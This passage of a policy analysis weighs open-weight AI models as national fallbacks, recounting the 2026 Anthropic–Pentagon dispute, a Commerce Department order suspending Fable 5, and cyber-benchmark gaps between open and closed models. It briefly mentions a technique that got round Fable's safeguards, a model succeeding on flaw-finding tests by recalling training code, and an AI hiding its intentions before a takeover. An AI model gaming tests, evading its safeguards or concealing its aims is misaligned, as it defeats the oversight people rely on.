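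People also disagree about which dangers justify acting before any harm appears. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts early limits to prevent a takeover by a superintelligent AI, since such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. It rejects them for criminal hacking, which already happens every day and society survives. An attack on a power grid fits neither case well. People would notice it at once, but a long blackout could do too much harm to justify waiting for one to show where the limits should have been.

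A strict threshold also harms some countries more than others. The United States would still have its closed models, while a dependent state could lose its only strong fallback. That is a good reason not to let the producer states set the threshold alone.

Foreign developers may ignore the threshold. The American vetting scheme of August 2026 is voluntary, and a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies cooperate to stay on good terms with Washington. "China doesn't care about that," the person added. If only American developers observed a threshold, it would reduce the number of strong American open models without reducing the number of Chinese ones.

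Recent news makes that outcome somewhat less likely. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), published on 4 December, describes a new framework under which DeepSeek may restrict the release of future weights. DeepSeek wrote the conditions itself and can presumably rewrite them, so they are far from a common standard. But the framework does show that a leading Chinese developer is willing to set limits on publication. A state that was counting on DeepSeek's next model to replace its ageing fallback may have to keep using the weights it has already stored.

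## Can a government lose access to a closed model?

Whether a stored fallback is worth its cost depends on how likely a government is to lose access to the model it rents. Most of the evidence comes from two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026. The government cut off its own supplier in the first and restricted that supplier's sales to others in the second, though people often treat the two as one story. In the spring, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because it disliked the company's terms. In June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from serving foreigners, and Americans lost access to the models too.

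### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In it, Judge Rita Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded those terms as a security risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

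The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

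On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

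Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

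Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Companies that had built Claude into products for the government had to work out what they were still allowed to sell. Their trade associations told the court about cancelled contracts and products that needed re-engineering.

The Pentagon moved much more slowly. Its chief information officer allowed 180 days for removal. The military had moved its Maven work by September, and Vincent reported that month that the remaining classified work was due to follow by October. So the replacement took roughly seven months, even though the Pentagon had a huge budget, several other suppliers, and an old supplier that was still providing the service, and few ministries could expect to do it faster.

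Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin suspended the bans in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

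The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would agree to do so. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling against the wider bans still stands.

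### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In March Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. If that were possible, it would be the best argument against closed models in defence. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it had no means of doing so. Once the company hands a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it has no access to it, so it can't see what users type, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test any new model Anthropic offers before approving it.

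A week after making the claim, Michael dropped it and wrote only about the risk from future updates. The government's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW’s true concern" and that the remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a later version. The D.C. Circuit accepted this, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared "that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

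Tampering is a risk with open models as well as closed ones, since any developer could hide something in its next release. A ministry's main protection is to test the new version while it keeps running the old one. It can do this with open weights or an installed closed model, but not with a model rented over the internet if the developer retires the old version.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon on different grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The argument has some merit. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, and no commander would want to plan around that call. But Anthropic had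 no technical way to enforce the limits, so a commander who skipped the call would have broken a contract and still had a working model. The loss of access would have come later, when Anthropic declined to supply the next model.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. It ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic complied that evening, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department had given no details of its security concern.

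The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreigners. A request to an online service identifies the account that sent it, but usually not the nationality of the person typing. An American bank's account, for example, may be used by an Indian engineer. To be sure of obeying the order that night, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

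The two sides disagree about why it happened, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks says that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyber weapon. He says the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the technique exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Its statement describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and repair it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had earlier tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

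Later in June the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a law firm's notice that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. It lifted the order entirely soon afterwards, and Fable returned after about three weeks. Customers had no say in the timing. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

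### A legal power that may not cover the case

The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers had to infer its legal basis. Rozenshtein and *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security) both point to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company, with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Just Security calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

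It is doubtful whether using Fable from abroad counts as an export. When a German engineer sends Fable a question, the answer goes to Germany, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. American export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend these controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover such use.

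The Commerce Department could reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they help to build tools for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. The argument would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. Whether the filters could do so was the point in dispute.

A company that ships model weights abroad is clearly exporting something, so Washington has clearer legal power to stop that delivery than to cut off an online service. That is awkward for a state that hopes to avoid a repeat of what happened in June by having a closed model installed on its own soil.

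A court might eventually have found the order unlawful, but that helped no one on 12 June, because Anthropic complied within hours, as most companies would if given a national security order. A foreign ministry that rents a model therefore depends on how its supplier behaves while the law is still unclear.

### How customers and allies reacted

Three days after the order, about 100 cybersecurity leaders published a letter demanding its reversal. They complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to The Next Web. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had already launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 13 June. It cited the order as evidence that customers cannot rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 percent.

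The order treated allies and adversaries alike, giving a British grid operator the same standing as a Chinese hacker. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, reported anger among Europeans and gains for Chinese competitors. Even after Washington reversed itself, a later CEPA commentary called doubts about the reliability of American suppliers justified. Brookings criticised the administration for "blindsiding allies and key trade partners" and urged it to review leading models jointly with them, through the G7 and the network of national safety institutes. In *Lawfare*, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, the order harmed allies and added very little security.

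### Three ways to lose a model

A government can lose access to a closed model if the supplier refuses to serve it, the supplier's own government forbids the service, or the supplier goes out of business. These cases need different remedies, but people who argue for open weights often cite one case to support a remedy for another.

| Cause of the loss | Open weights on the state's own machines | Closed model already installed | Contract terms |
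|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier refuses | The copy keeps running | The copy keeps running, but the licence may end and updates stop | Can require notice and help with the move to another supplier |
| The supplier's government forbids it | The copy keeps running | The copy probably keeps running, without updates or support | Little help, because the supplier has to obey the order |
| The supplier fails commercially | The copy keeps running, and other firms can maintain it | The copy keeps running until it needs work that only the supplier could do | Can require a third party to hold the weights and release them on bankruptcy |

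An installed closed model does better in this comparison than advocates of open weights usually acknowledge. Its main weakness is that the state can only have it delivered with the consent of the developer and possibly the US government.

Some refusals are much less serious than a supplier withdrawing its model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that Claude declined some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic and its partners arranged for it to use Claude in a way that suited its work. A contract that requires the supplier to fix such problems quickly would deal with most of them.

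Commercial failure has not yet deprived any government of a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski consider it a real risk because most frontier developers carry more debt, relative to their income, than investors in almost any other industry would tolerate. Political trouble could also cause a commercial failure. Anthropic told the California court that the Pentagon's bans could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with concerns. Anthropic could absorb such a loss, but a smaller developer might not survive it.

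The Pentagon dispute is hard to place in the table. It began when a supplier refused to change its terms, but Treasury staff lost access to Claude because their own president ordered them to stop using it. Open weights don't protect against such an order, since a government can just as easily order its agencies to delete an open-weight model.

### How much two cases can show

These events may not generalise to other suppliers. Both involved Anthropic, which was in a bitter public quarrel with the administration. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, and Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Perhaps the lesson is only that a ministry should avoid suppliers that are fighting with Washington, although in January few people would have considered Anthropic one of them.

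The June order also did less damage than people generally believe. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so no power company could have built its defences around it. Customers still had the older Claude models they had been using the week before. And the government had its own reason to end the ban quickly, because a long one would have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

Still, the suddenness of the cutoff should worry a defence ministry more than its short duration reassures it. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude in an orderly way, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning in June. If a similar order had covered every Claude model, customers could not have moved complicated systems to another model within three weeks, and an attacker would have had time to take advantage. A three-week outage once a year would make a service unavailable about 6 percent of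 the time, which no grid operator would accept from a telephone company.

The next order might also have a different motive. The June order was about a suspected flaw in a model, and the dispute ended once the government was satisfied, or at least wanted to move on. If Washington cut off a country to put pressure on it, it would intend the harm, and the order would probably last until the country gave way. Neither 2026 case was like this. They show that the government can act very quickly against a supplier, but they are little evidence of whether it would do so against an ally.

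### The reply from satellite navigation

Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison with GPS answers the complaint that two cases are too few. Europe built Galileo because Washington could deny it the GPS signal in a crisis, and did not wait for that to happen. By that reasoning, a dependent state needs to know only that an AI shutdown is possible and would be very damaging, not that shutdowns have happened often.

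The comparison with Galileo is a better argument for a backup than for a rival. Galileo offered its first services in 2016, some sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, and was still useful because satellite navigation improves slowly. A frontier model that arrived sixteen years late would be obsolete. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves report that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A Galileo for AI would therefore need repeated funding, and more of it each time.

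Europe also kept using GPS alongside its own system, Galileo. Modern phones receive signals from both at once, so Galileo adds almost nothing to the user's costs and takes over automatically if GPS fails. Keeping a second AI model ready takes hardware, staff and practice. But a state can start with a model that someone else has already published, whereas Europe had to launch its own satellites.

### The same test applied to open weights

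A ministry that has stored Kimi K3 keeps its copy whatever happens to Moonshot, but unlike a paying customer, it has no contract for the next version.

Beijing could tell Chinese developers not to release their best weights abroad, and the ministry would have no recourse. DeepSeek has already said that it may hold back future weights for safety reasons. Washington also has some influence, even over Chinese models. The Next Web reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Sanctions could not erase a copy in a Danish data centre, but they could deter cloud companies that host the model, contractors that maintain it, and any utility that borrows from American banks. A developer can also attach a stricter licence to its next release.

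Commercial failure threatens developers of open-weight models at least as much as developers of closed ones, because they find it harder to charge for their models. Nathan Lambert, who started the ATOM Project, said in March that he had long expected a year in which many open-model efforts would fail because they were too expensive and too similar to one another. That hasn't happened so far. More companies released strong open-weight models in the second half of 2026 than in the first, with Amazon and Reflection among them. But a ministry planning for ten years should not assume that they will all continue.

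A state can lose its supply of open-weight models for much the same reasons as it can lose a closed one, but the loss takes effect more slowly. A ministry that rents a model over the internet can lose it in an evening, while a ministry with a stored copy can keep using it as it gradually falls behind newer models, and has months to find a replacement. That extra time matters a lot for a power grid or an air-defence network, but less for jobs that need the best model available, such as hunting for unknown flaws.

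### Why Ball and Lambert expect open models to gain

Lambert and Dean Ball discussed the Pentagon dispute in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* in the week of the designation. They disapproved of the designation but agreed that such events would help open models in the long run.

Before the action against Anthropic, foreign officials had told Ball they feared that an American president might get angry with a country such as Brazil and turn off public services that ran on American closed models. Ball argues that the action gave them more reason for that fear and gave American companies reason to share it. Because a government can regulate any commercial relationship with an AI developer, Ball expects customers to look for a way to use AI without one. Ball calls open weights "the insurance policy" in a long struggle between governments and citizens over a technology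 that both will depend on.

Three months later, the June order came close to what those officials had feared, though it targeted a company rather than a country. The argument has held up well as a forecast of demand.

Ball and Lambert both said that the supply of open models is the weak point. Ball was "fairly bearish" about open models for the next five years, because the leading American developers have more computing power, data and talent, and each advantage adds to the others. Lambert doubted that anyone would keep giving away models that cost more and more to train. They considered a billionaire donor, a consortium of large companies, and sovereign wealth funds as possible funders. Ball thought the dispute had made a global consortium more likely, and disliked the idea. Later, at OpenAI, he complained that open weights discourage investment in frontier training. That complaint is compatible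 with his earlier view, because a customer can want open models as insurance even if supplying them ruins the developer.

Lambert also pointed out that a working product needs more than weights, including software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. Lambert guessed that running a very large open model as a system like Claude might cost $100,000 a day. Some of the best open models had worked badly for weeks after release because other software was not ready for them. A ministry that waits until its supplier disappears to download an open model will face these problems when it already needs a working replacement.

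The argument also misses a point that Lambert came close to identifying, which is that distrust of one supplier helps its closed competitors as well as open ones. Customers who distrust an online service can ask for a closed model on their own premises, and Lambert saw no reason why a developer couldn't sell one with suitable protection for the weights. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed with open-weight suppliers among others in May, but it replaced Claude in its daily work with closed models from other companies. A rich customer with several domestic suppliers has plenty of closed models to choose from, so Ball's argument applies more strongly to Brazil than to the United States.

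### What would settle the question

A government can lose access to a closed model, but how often this will happen and how much harm it will do are uncertain.

The D.C. Circuit's decision on a rehearing will affect American agencies and contractors, since it bears on how freely the Pentagon can expel a domestic supplier. It will matter little to foreign customers, for whom Congress's actions are more important. If the Remote Access Security Act became law, it would largely remove the main legal doubt about orders like the one in June, and the risk of losing access would become a permanent feature of renting American models. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for such orders, which would leave the power in place but make its use easier to predict.

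The most telling evidence would be another order. If Washington restricted a model that allies had used for a year, or acted against a company it had no dispute with, the June order would be hard to keep treating as an accident. The fear of losing access would start to look exaggerated if no ally lost it for several years, despite the usual disputes over tariffs and defence spending.

A government could measure the harm now by switching off a ministry's rented model for a week without warning staff, and recording which work stopped, which continued on the fallback, and how long each team took to recover. One published exercise of this kind would be better evidence of the value of a stored copy than either of the American disputes.

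## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and where that matters

An open-weight model is less useful as a fallback the further it trails the closed model it has to replace. Governments have measured this gap most carefully for cyber work. In British tests, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Those open models were Chinese, and American ones probably trailed by several more months. A lag of this size hardly affects translation, but it can be decisive against an opponent with a better model.

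### Scores, months and dollars

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare test scores on a given date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 60 on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the leading closed models scored 61 to 63. The index averages many tests, so models with similar scores can still differ greatly on the hardest ones.

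Percentages also obscure differences between models that get nearly everything right. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, therefore uses a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from exam marking. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks has even odds, so a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one and solves about 91 percent. A rise of only four percentage points, from 95 to 99 percent, multiplies the odds by about five and is worth nearly 290 points.

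The gap is easier to understand in months. Evaluators find the closed model that performed about as well as the open one and count the time between their releases. UK AISI did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model it had tested for cyber work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had few such networks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

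How far open models trail closed ones depends heavily on when the delay is measured. The delay grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open model, and a single release can cut it in half.

Open-weight models are often cheaper than closed ones for the same task. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so a ministry that bought its own machines would pay a different amount. The comparison also excludes every task the cheaper model can't do, and a ministry may need those tasks most.

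### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests.

One was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks concerns a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs websites' code inside the Chrome browser. The model has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. It earns credit for milestones such as crashing the software, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and taking control of what the software does next. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

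K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But it didn't reach the last milestone on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20. K3's score came from earlier steps, so 32 percent overstates how close it came to finishing an attack.

The other test, called "The Last Ones", simulated a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave each model initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

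Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed at most once in about 15 percent of ten-attempt tests. The network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route for the attacker, so the results are weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-guarded power company.

The institutes switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A government with special access to a closed model should therefore expect something like the measured gap. A utility that rents the ordinary version may find the gap smaller, because the closed model will refuse some of the work. Woodward and Rogoyski note this caveat and add that K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench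 alone and is less certain than the other models' scores. They still judge the gap "real but narrowing".

K3 was further behind than the weaker GLM-5.2, which AISI had just put only four to seven months back, because closed models improved suddenly in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from before that jump. AISI warned that its figures were not a prediction of whether open models would make a similar jump.

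### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, after tests with selected security partners. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on the CyberGym test, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

The CyberGym score is the less informative of the two. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that CyberGym uses flaws that are already known, so it doesn't measure the ability to find them. When the test's creators also looked for new flaws, they confirmed nine from 759 crashes. A grid operator that wants to find unknown flaws in its control software can learn little from a high CyberGym score.

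CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The claim that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview within five months comes from Anthropic, though people often attach it to CAISI's finding. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both models as strong at building complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, so on this test the delay was a little under five months.

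The research institute Epoch AI found a longer delay. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic compared models on exploit building, while Epoch's index, described by Ho (2026) in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Anthropic also had mixed motives. It wants powerful open models tested before release, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but it has no commercial reason to tell customers that a free model equals its own.

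In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China concluded, largely from Anthropic's comparison, that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cyber work. They are probably right about exploit building, but Epoch's broader figure for the gap is still six months or slightly more.

Two other groups confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance on earlier open models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December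 2025, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

Irregular also found that models can pass many tests of this kind partly from memory. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, the model often recalled the original code from its training and could spot what had changed. Such recall contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it may not favour either side, but it makes all of them look better at finding flaws than they would be on a utility's private software.

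### Chinese and American open models

The table collects the delays for the leading open-weight models, all of them Chinese from 2026 on.

| Open-weight model | Kind of work | Closed models at the same level | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | Various | 6–10 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months | CAISI |
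| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber, about fifteen benchmarks | Best models of early 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Under 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |

The evidence on American open models is thinner and comes mostly from the companies that make them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, so no American one was clearly better. In Reflection's own tests, Beam matched GLM-5.2, which is four months older. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, so if Reflection's tests are fair, Beam trailed the closed models by about ten months.

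Amazon's own comparison suggests that its Ergo model has since narrowed the gap between American and Chinese open models, but the private business tasks on which Ergo led are not much like defending a network. Until an independent evaluator tests Ergo on cyber work, a government that refuses Chinese models should assume that the open model it falls back on will be further behind closed models than the table suggests.

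### From months to the length of a task

An official deciding which jobs to hand over to a model needs to know how a six-month delay affects the tasks it can do. Measurements by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offer a way to estimate this. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months since 2024.

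If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every D months, a model that trails by m months can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(m/D). Suppose the best closed model succeeds on half of its attempts at an eight-hour job. The table shows the length of job at which the open-weight model would have the same success rate.

| Delay | Length doubles every 4 months | Length doubles every 7 months |
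|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 7 months | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |

At the faster doubling rate, which is probably the better guide, the open-weight model can do between a third and a half of a day's work unattended, while the closed one can do a full day's. Staff can often close that gap by dividing a job into smaller pieces and checking each one, but they may not have time to do this during an attack.

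Under this formula, a shorter delay doesn't always mean a smaller gap. At a doubling time of seven months, a delay of eight months shortens the task by a factor of 2.2. If the doubling time fell to four months, a delay of five and a half months would shorten it by a factor of 2.6.

These figures are rough, partly because the tests are becoming too easy for frontier models. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with the existing trend. The method also measures only software work, and progress in translation or intelligence analysis may differ.

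### Which jobs need the newest model

An older model is usually good enough for a job whose difficulty stays the same. Translating a maintenance manual, for example, does not become harder when an enemy acquires a better model. Searching software for unknown flaws can become harder, because an attacker may be searching the same software and the defender has to find the flaws first.

| Job | What sets the standard | Is a model that trails by six months enough? |
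|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarising documents | The documents | Yes, after checks in the languages concerned |
| Planning repairs and supplies | The equipment | Yes |
| Routine code review | Mostly the programmers' ordinary mistakes | Usually, with good tools around it |
| Sorting security logs | The attacker's skill at hiding | At present, since most attacks are easy to notice |
| Investigating a break-in | The attacker's methods | Often, but difficult cases need a better model |
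| Mock attacks on one's own network | The best model a likely attacker has | Only against weaker attackers |
| Finding unknown flaws | The best model a likely attacker has | Only against weaker attackers |

The best evidence on this gap comes from routine code review. The security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw in web programs that lets a user open someone else's records by changing a number in a request. Its score combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, against 37 and 28 percent for two setups of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 percent. For this job, a utility would probably gain more from better tools than from a newer model.

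Sorting logs looks routine today, but it could come to require models that keep pace with those used by attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks run by AI models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If future models learn to attack quietly, an older model may no longer detect their attacks.

Small differences matter much more in the search for unknown flaws. Suppose the newest closed model can find 100 flaws in the software that controls a substation, and an older open-weight model can find 60 of them. If the operator uses the older model and repairs all 60, an attacker with the newer one still has 40 to choose from and needs only one that gives access.

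How much the gap between open and closed models matters to an operator depends on who might attack it. Criminals who rely on downloaded weights have no better model than a defender who downloads the same ones. An intelligence service in a state that produces AI models may have models that nobody else can rent, and then even a closed model from a friendly supplier could be too old. The gap matters most against attackers in between, who have stolen a good closed model, got around its safeguards, or gained access to it through a front company.

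### Whether the gap will widen

The main reason to expect the gap to widen is that frontier training gets more expensive every year, and developers that give away their weights struggle to earn that money back.

Closed developers also hold back models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so measuring the delay from public releases understates their lead. The frontier has moved again since GLM-5.3. In November METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but even partial help gives an advantage to whoever has the best model.

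Open developers may also publish less. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, China's laboratories could keep pace with American ones while the best open-weight model fell further behind the closed ones.

Limits on distillation are harder to assess. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cyber work. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write exploits, and a model trained on their answers can't learn much from refusals. If so, open models should continue to trail most in the areas where closed models have the strictest safeguards.

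But some evidence points the other way. dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test of ten break-in scenarios, including the takeover of an account at a large American bank. GLM 5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6, the model from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it. GLM-5.3 is a stronger example. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the improvement to further training in simulated environments (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). If that account is right, Z.ai made most of the improvement in two months without training a larger model from scratch. Stricter controls on distillation would then slow such work less than American officials hope, though Z.ai has an interest in describing its progress as its own.

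The gap could also appear to narrow if American laboratories delay their releases. Axios reported in August that some were doing so over security risks, while Chinese laboratories continued to train open models for cyber work. A gap measured from public release dates would then shrink even if unreleased American models were as far ahead as ever.

AISI's measurements show open models trailing closed ones in cyber work by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026, but they cover few models and stop before any open model had matched the jump closed models made in April. The delay will most likely stay roughly within that range, growing after each big closed release and shrinking when an open developer catches up. A government choosing a fallback should plan for the long end of the range, since it can't choose when it will lose its main model.

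### Tests that would narrow the range

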